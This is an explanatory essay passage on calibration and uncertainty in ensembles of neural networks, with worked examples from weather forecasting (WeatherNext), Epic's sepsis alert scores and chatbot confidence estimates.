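Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications*, trained ensembles of ten networks to predict which of three proteins binds to a stretch of human RNA, then applied them to eight coronavirus genomes. They set a threshold for disagreement that only 5% of human sequences exceeded. 26% of the viral sequences exceeded it, so disagreement was informative, but the threshold missed about three quarters of them. Two other methods, a Bayesian neural network and one that randomly switches off parts of a single network, detected 35% and 41%.

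### Too little confidence on familiar data

On familiar inputs, an ensemble of well-calibrated models can be underconfident. Suppose three models choose between two classes. Each gives its choice a score of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The ensemble averages their scores, so it chooses the class that at least two of them favor, which is right 78.4% of the time. Its score for that class is 0.7 when all three agree and about 0.567 when they split, or 0.616 on average. Averaging has raised the accuracy and lowered the scores, leaving the ensemble underconfident by about 17 points.

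McAfee and Barnes found this effect on simulated years like those in the training data. Averaged over all forecast lengths, each ensemble was more accurate than any of its members. It was still fairly well calibrated, but its ECE was worse than that of almost every member, mainly because its scores for the next few months were too low. Most earlier studies had found that ensembles improve calibration, probably because the members in those studies were overconfident, so lowering the scores helped.

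Temperature scaling largely corrects the problem. In the version that McAfee and Barnes used, it changes the ensemble's scores like this:

qₖ = pₖ^(1/T) / (p₁^(1/T) + … + p_K^(1/T))

K is the number of classes, and T, the temperature, is a single number chosen to give the best results on held-out data. A temperature above 1 makes the scores more equal, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. Temperature doesn't change the order of the classes, so the ensemble's decision stays the same. For the three models above, a temperature of 1/3 works almost perfectly. It turns 0.7 into 0.927, matching the 92.7% of cases where the models are right when they all agree, and 0.567 into 0.691, close to the true rate of 70%. McAfee and Barnes fitted a separate temperature for each forecast length, which brought the ensembles' ECE into the same range as their members'.

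This remedy has a drawback on strange inputs. If two networks give the shoe 0.97 for a 2 and one gives it 0.97 for a 7, the ensemble's score for 2 is 0.65. A temperature of 1/3 raises it to 0.89, reversing much of the drop in confidence from averaging. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner found a similar drawback when they recalibrated single underconfident networks on clean photographs. PAIR's essay mentions neither the underconfidence nor the remedy, so readers may conclude that lower scores are always better.

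Calibrating each network separately and then averaging can leave the ensemble underconfident, as Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025) explain in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*. They recommend instead choosing one temperature by how well the whole ensemble performs. In their tests on images, graphs, tables and text, tuning the ensemble as a whole generally matched or beat tuning the members separately, but the size of the gain varied a lot.

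The most extreme case of underconfidence comes from the genomics study, although averaging may not be the cause. Saran and colleagues trained ten networks to recognize four types of bone marrow cell. The ensemble was right 99% of the time, but its average top score was only 0.75. The researchers attribute this to the networks disagreeing about cells that they all classify correctly. However, when every network chooses the same class, the ensemble's top score is the average of the networks' top scores. If the networks did all classify these cells correctly, their own top scores must also have averaged about 0.75, so they were underconfident before averaging.

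The disagreement between these networks was also a poor guide to their mistakes. Among the 10% of cells they disagreed on most, 93% were of one type and only 0.6% were misclassified, compared with 1.1% of all cells. The same study found that ensembles were well calibrated on DNA and RNA sequences, so the problem was specific to the cell data or to the small networks trained on it.

### Larger networks and cheaper ensembles

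An ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much computation to train and run as a single network. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) questions whether that is worthwhile when the alternative is one larger network. Ovadia and colleagues had tested a version of this by doubling the filters in their single networks. The wider networks were no more accurate or better calibrated than the originals on moderately or heavily damaged photographs. This counts against the idea that ensembles do well merely because they are bigger, but the wider networks were still smaller than the ensembles. Doubling the filters gives a typical layer about four times as many weights, while the ensembles had ten times as many.

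PAIR describes some alternatives that need less computing power than full ensembles. Efficient ensembles fit several members into one network. In BatchEnsemble, the members share most of their weights, and each adds a small set of its own. Another method, MIMO, trains one network to handle several inputs at once and give a separate answer for each. To make a prediction, the network takes several copies of the same input and averages its answers. PAIR also suggests training bigger models on more data, in the hope that they will form better internal representations and so draw better boundaries.

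The remaining alternative is the Gaussian process, which PAIR describes as a carefully weighted average over infinitely many models. It takes a lot of computation, so researchers sometimes use an approximate version for only the last layer of a network, which PAIR calls a kind of infinite ensemble of the last layer. Plex, the project on large text and image models, tried this along with efficient ensembles and additional data. The method is attractive mainly because its scores can depend directly on how far an input is from the training data, unlike those from the averages of linear models above.

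The scores near 0.5 for distant points in the study by Grefsrud and colleagues show the benefit, but their Gaussian process worked directly on each point's two coordinates. A last layer receives only the network's internal representation of an image. If the earlier layers represent a shoe much like a 2, the last layer will treat it as familiar and may still give 2 a high score.

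## The same problems in weather forecasts, hospital alerts and chatbots

Both of Google PAIR's essays use toy examples. Neither discusses the systems below, and the links to them come from other research.

### Weather: four networks, many forecasts

WeatherNext 2 is an AI model that forecasts global weather. Google announced in *WeatherNext 2* that it had used the technology to upgrade forecasts in Search, Gemini, Pixel Weather and a weather service for developers. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, called functional generative networks.

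The model combines four networks trained separately from different random starting points, as in a deep ensemble. Each network takes the two latest states of the atmosphere, predicts the state six hours later and feeds the result back in until it has a 15-day forecast. At every step a fresh set of 32 random numbers slightly alters the network's internal settings, so the same network can produce many different forecasts. In the tests each network made 14, and the model pooled all 56 rather than averaging class scores. The probability of a heatwave is the share of those 56 forecasts in which one occurs. The random numbers represent what nobody could predict from the inputs, while the differences between the four networks represent doubt about the model itself, the kind of doubt PAIR's second essay is about.

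A proper scoring rule enters as the training penalty. It is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the Brier score from yes-or-no events to quantities such as temperature. It takes the Brier penalty for the forecast "below z degrees" at every possible z and adds them all up. In training, each network makes two forecasts, x₁ and x₂, of an outcome y, and the penalty is

½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|

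The first part raises the penalty for error, and the second lowers it for spread among the forecasts. Suppose tomorrow will be either 18 or 22 degrees, with equal chances. A network that always forecasts 20 has an average penalty of 2. One that picks 18 or 22 at random for each forecast has an average penalty of 1, although it is wrong by 4 degrees half the time. One that exaggerates the uncertainty and picks 10 or 30 has an average penalty of 5. The network gets the lowest average penalty when its forecasts match the real uncertainty.

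Forecasters check this by dividing the spread of an ensemble by the typical error of its mean. A ratio below 1 indicates overconfidence. Alet and colleagues found ratios close to 1 at all forecast lengths. The ratio is an average over many situations, so it can be near 1 because errors cancel out, as can also happen within a bucket.

The new model had a better CRPS than GenCast, Google's previous best, on 99.9% of the combinations of variable, altitude and forecast length, by 6.5% on average. A single network of GenCast's size, with simpler training, already beat GenCast on more than 90% of these combinations, by 2.7% on average, and further training raised the average improvement to 4%. The full model combined four networks, but it also used larger networks and shorter time steps, so the ensemble may account for only part of the remaining gain. The team also had to discard and retrain one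 network that produced unstable forecasts, which shows that each network in an ensemble needs to be checked individually.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026), an outside evaluation, compared WeatherNext 2's temperature forecasts over land in 2022 with those of the physics-based ensemble from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's CRPS was 25% better. For every 100 heat records expected from WeatherNext 2's probabilities, about 97 occurred, compared with 148 for the ECMWF ensemble. Between 39% and 45% of records were hotter than every forecast in the ECMWF ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. However, Google's team had used 2022 to check its designs during development, so the year was not an entirely fresh test.

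A standard statistical correction much improved the older system, the ECMWF ensemble, which then missed only 9% to 16% of records entirely. But it now predicted too many records, with 72 occurring for every 100 expected.

Rain, PAIR's own example, is harder. In *WeatherNext 3*, Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts of at least 1 millimeter of rain in six hours with satellite estimates, and found WeatherNext 2 overconfident. It had learned about rain from reconstructions of past weather, which have known biases. WeatherNext 3 was better calibrated, but Google had trained it on the same satellite estimates, so the comparison is somewhat unfair.

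WeatherNext 3 has only two networks. To keep the forecasts from becoming too similar, Google switches off different random parts of each network for every forecast. Rasp and colleagues explain that a network learns how much spread to produce from its errors in training, which are smaller than its errors on new data, so without extra spread it would be overconfident. Forecasts of cyclones' strength and size still had too little spread, and the shortfall was larger than in WeatherNext 2. The new model began to power Search, Gemini and Maps in September 2026, according to Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026).

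### Hospitals: what a sepsis score of 37 means

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a model that scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) summarizes an outside test that found the model had poor discrimination and calibration. Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan looked back at 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. They measured discrimination by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for random scoring. With alerts at a score of 6 or higher, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of those with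 sepsis. About one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis.

Results varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in other outside tests. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Warnings would presumably be most useful at these hospitals.

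Epic released a second version in 2022. It is built from many small decision trees, and each hospital can tune it on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had tuned it first. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites. To compare the sites, the researchers found the cutoff score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

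| Health system | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Flagged scores followed by sepsis during the stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 14 | 13% | 13% |
| Oregon | 29 | 26% | 26% |
| Emory | 37 | 25% | 14% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% | 24% |

The last column differs from the one before it because the model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes, so one patient can contribute hundreds of scores. It also shows why these scores should not be read as percentages. If a score of 37 meant a 37% chance of sepsis during the stay, at least 37% of the flagged scores at Emory would have preceded sepsis, but only 14% did. Early treatment prompted by the alerts might explain part of the gap, though sepsis rates stayed about the same after the new version arrived.

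The answer also depends on the period, because a single number can't be the right probability both for the next four hours and for the whole hospital stay. Only 2% to 4% of flagged scores preceded sepsis within four hours, so staff would have to check between 24 and 69 alerts to find one such case.

Epic said in a statement quoted by TechTarget that local tuning is designed to address differences between sites. The better AUROCs are consistent with that, but a hospital still can't use another hospital's alert threshold.

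### Skew the score or move the threshold?

Google PAIR's first essay closes with a note about a model used to decide which patients need a test for a disease. Missing a case may be worse than testing a healthy person, so "we may not want a perfectly calibrated model" but one with scores skewed towards one class. PAIR refers readers to statistical decision theory for the details. A simpler approach, suggested by that theory, is to keep the scores calibrated and move the threshold for testing.

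Suppose a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm. For a patient whose chance of sepsis is p, raising the alarm has an expected cost of 1 − p, and staying silent has an expected cost of 9p. The alarm is the better choice when

1 − p < 9p, or p > 0.1

In general, the threshold is the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a missed case. Skewing the scores can give exactly the same decisions as changing the threshold. Multiplying the odds of every score by nine turns 0.1 into 0.5, so a hospital could then use the ordinary threshold of 0.5. But the skewed scores mix the probability of a case with the harm of each kind of error. A ward with fewer nurses, where false alarms are more disruptive, would have to undo the skew before applying its own threshold. The scores would also no longer add up to the expected number of cases. Weather forecasters keep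 probabilities separate from costs. When Alet and colleagues measured the value of forecasts of extreme weather, they used the same probabilities for many different ratios of the cost of preparing to the loss that preparation prevents.

Skewing the predictions can be reasonable if the software has a fixed threshold that nobody can change. Giving serious errors more weight in training may also help a simple model fit patients near the decision threshold. In both cases, the model's output is better treated as a ranking than as a probability.

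The threshold rule does rely on calibration. Suppose 1,000 patients have a score of 0.15, but only 5% of them develop sepsis. Following the rule produces 950 false alarms. Staying silent would have missed 50 cases, which are as bad as 450 false alarms if each missed case counts as nine. The opposite error is worse here. If 1,000 patients have a score of 0.08 and 20% develop sepsis, following the rule misses 200 cases, which are as bad as 1,800 false alarms, when raising alarms would have produced only 800. Both errors can occur even if the scores rank patients perfectly. At Emory, where scores of 37 and above preceded sepsis only 14% of the time, a doctor who read a score of 15 as a 15% chance would probably be acting on patients whose risk was well below the 10% threshold.

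### Chatbots: three different probabilities

A language model is a classifier with a very large number of classes, the words or pieces of words that might come next. Its first stage of training uses a proper scoring rule, the logarithmic score, which gives some reason to expect calibrated probabilities. But these are probabilities of what text comes next. If 30% of the sentences that begin "The capital of Australia is" continued with "Sydney", a perfectly calibrated model would give "Sydney" a probability of 0.3, even though the capital is Canberra.

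The probability of a whole answer is even harder to interpret. An answer of ten words, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of only about 0.35. The rest is spread over other wordings, many of which mean the same thing.

A chatbot can also state its confidence in words, as in "I'm 90% sure", but it generates that sentence the same way it generates any other text. The model might give "90" a probability of 0.4 as the next word and "80" a probability of 0.35, and neither probability has to match the 90% that the reader sees.

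The reader wants to know how likely the answer is to be true. Testers can compare stated confidence with the share of correct answers, as with the rain scores, but the result holds only for questions like the ones tested. A chatbot that is calibrated on school geography may be badly overconfident about obscure case law.

Later training can weaken the link further, because developers reward answers that people or automatic graders prefer, and this reward may not be a proper scoring rule. If a grader gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Applying the Brier score to the stated confidence would instead reward honest confidence estimates.

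### When models share their mistakes

PAIR's second essay might suggest asking several chatbots and trusting the answer they agree on. The main condition is that their mistakes are independent, according to Simply Curious' *How I tried to build a crowd of AIs* (2026), a blog post about combining four models from different companies. Averaging guesses at an ox's weight works if people guess too high or too low for unrelated reasons, but not if the light makes the ox look heavy to everyone.

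Suppose five chatbots each answer 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right 84% of the time, and adding more chatbots would push that towards 100%. Now suppose they all get the same 20% of questions wrong, perhaps because they learned the same myths, and their mistakes on the rest are independent. Each chatbot is still right 70% of the time overall, but the vote is right only 79% of the time, and adding more chatbots can't raise that above 80%.

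Agreement also becomes misleading in this second case. The five chatbots are unanimous on 61% of the questions, but their unanimous answer is right only 67% of the time, which is worse than asking one of them. Real overlap is unlikely to be so all-or-nothing, but the example shows how a shared mistake can look like the most certain answer.

For numerical forecasts there is a standard formula. If n models have errors of equal variance σ², and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

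σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With a correlation of 0.5, five models reduce the variance by 40%, and infinitely many would reduce it by only 50%.

Chatbots from different companies probably share many mistakes because they are trained on overlapping text with similar methods. Asking one chatbot the same question five times is an even weaker check than comparing different chatbots, because the answers vary only through the random choice of words. Repeated forecasts from one of WeatherNext's networks have the same weakness.

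WeatherNext shows that training on different data can reduce the errors an ensemble's networks share. All four networks in the second version learned from the same reconstructions of past weather, so a fifth would have learned the same biases. The third version has only two networks, yet for short forecasts its CRPS for temperature at weather stations is up to 30% better. Rasp and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to training directly on measurements from stations and satellites.
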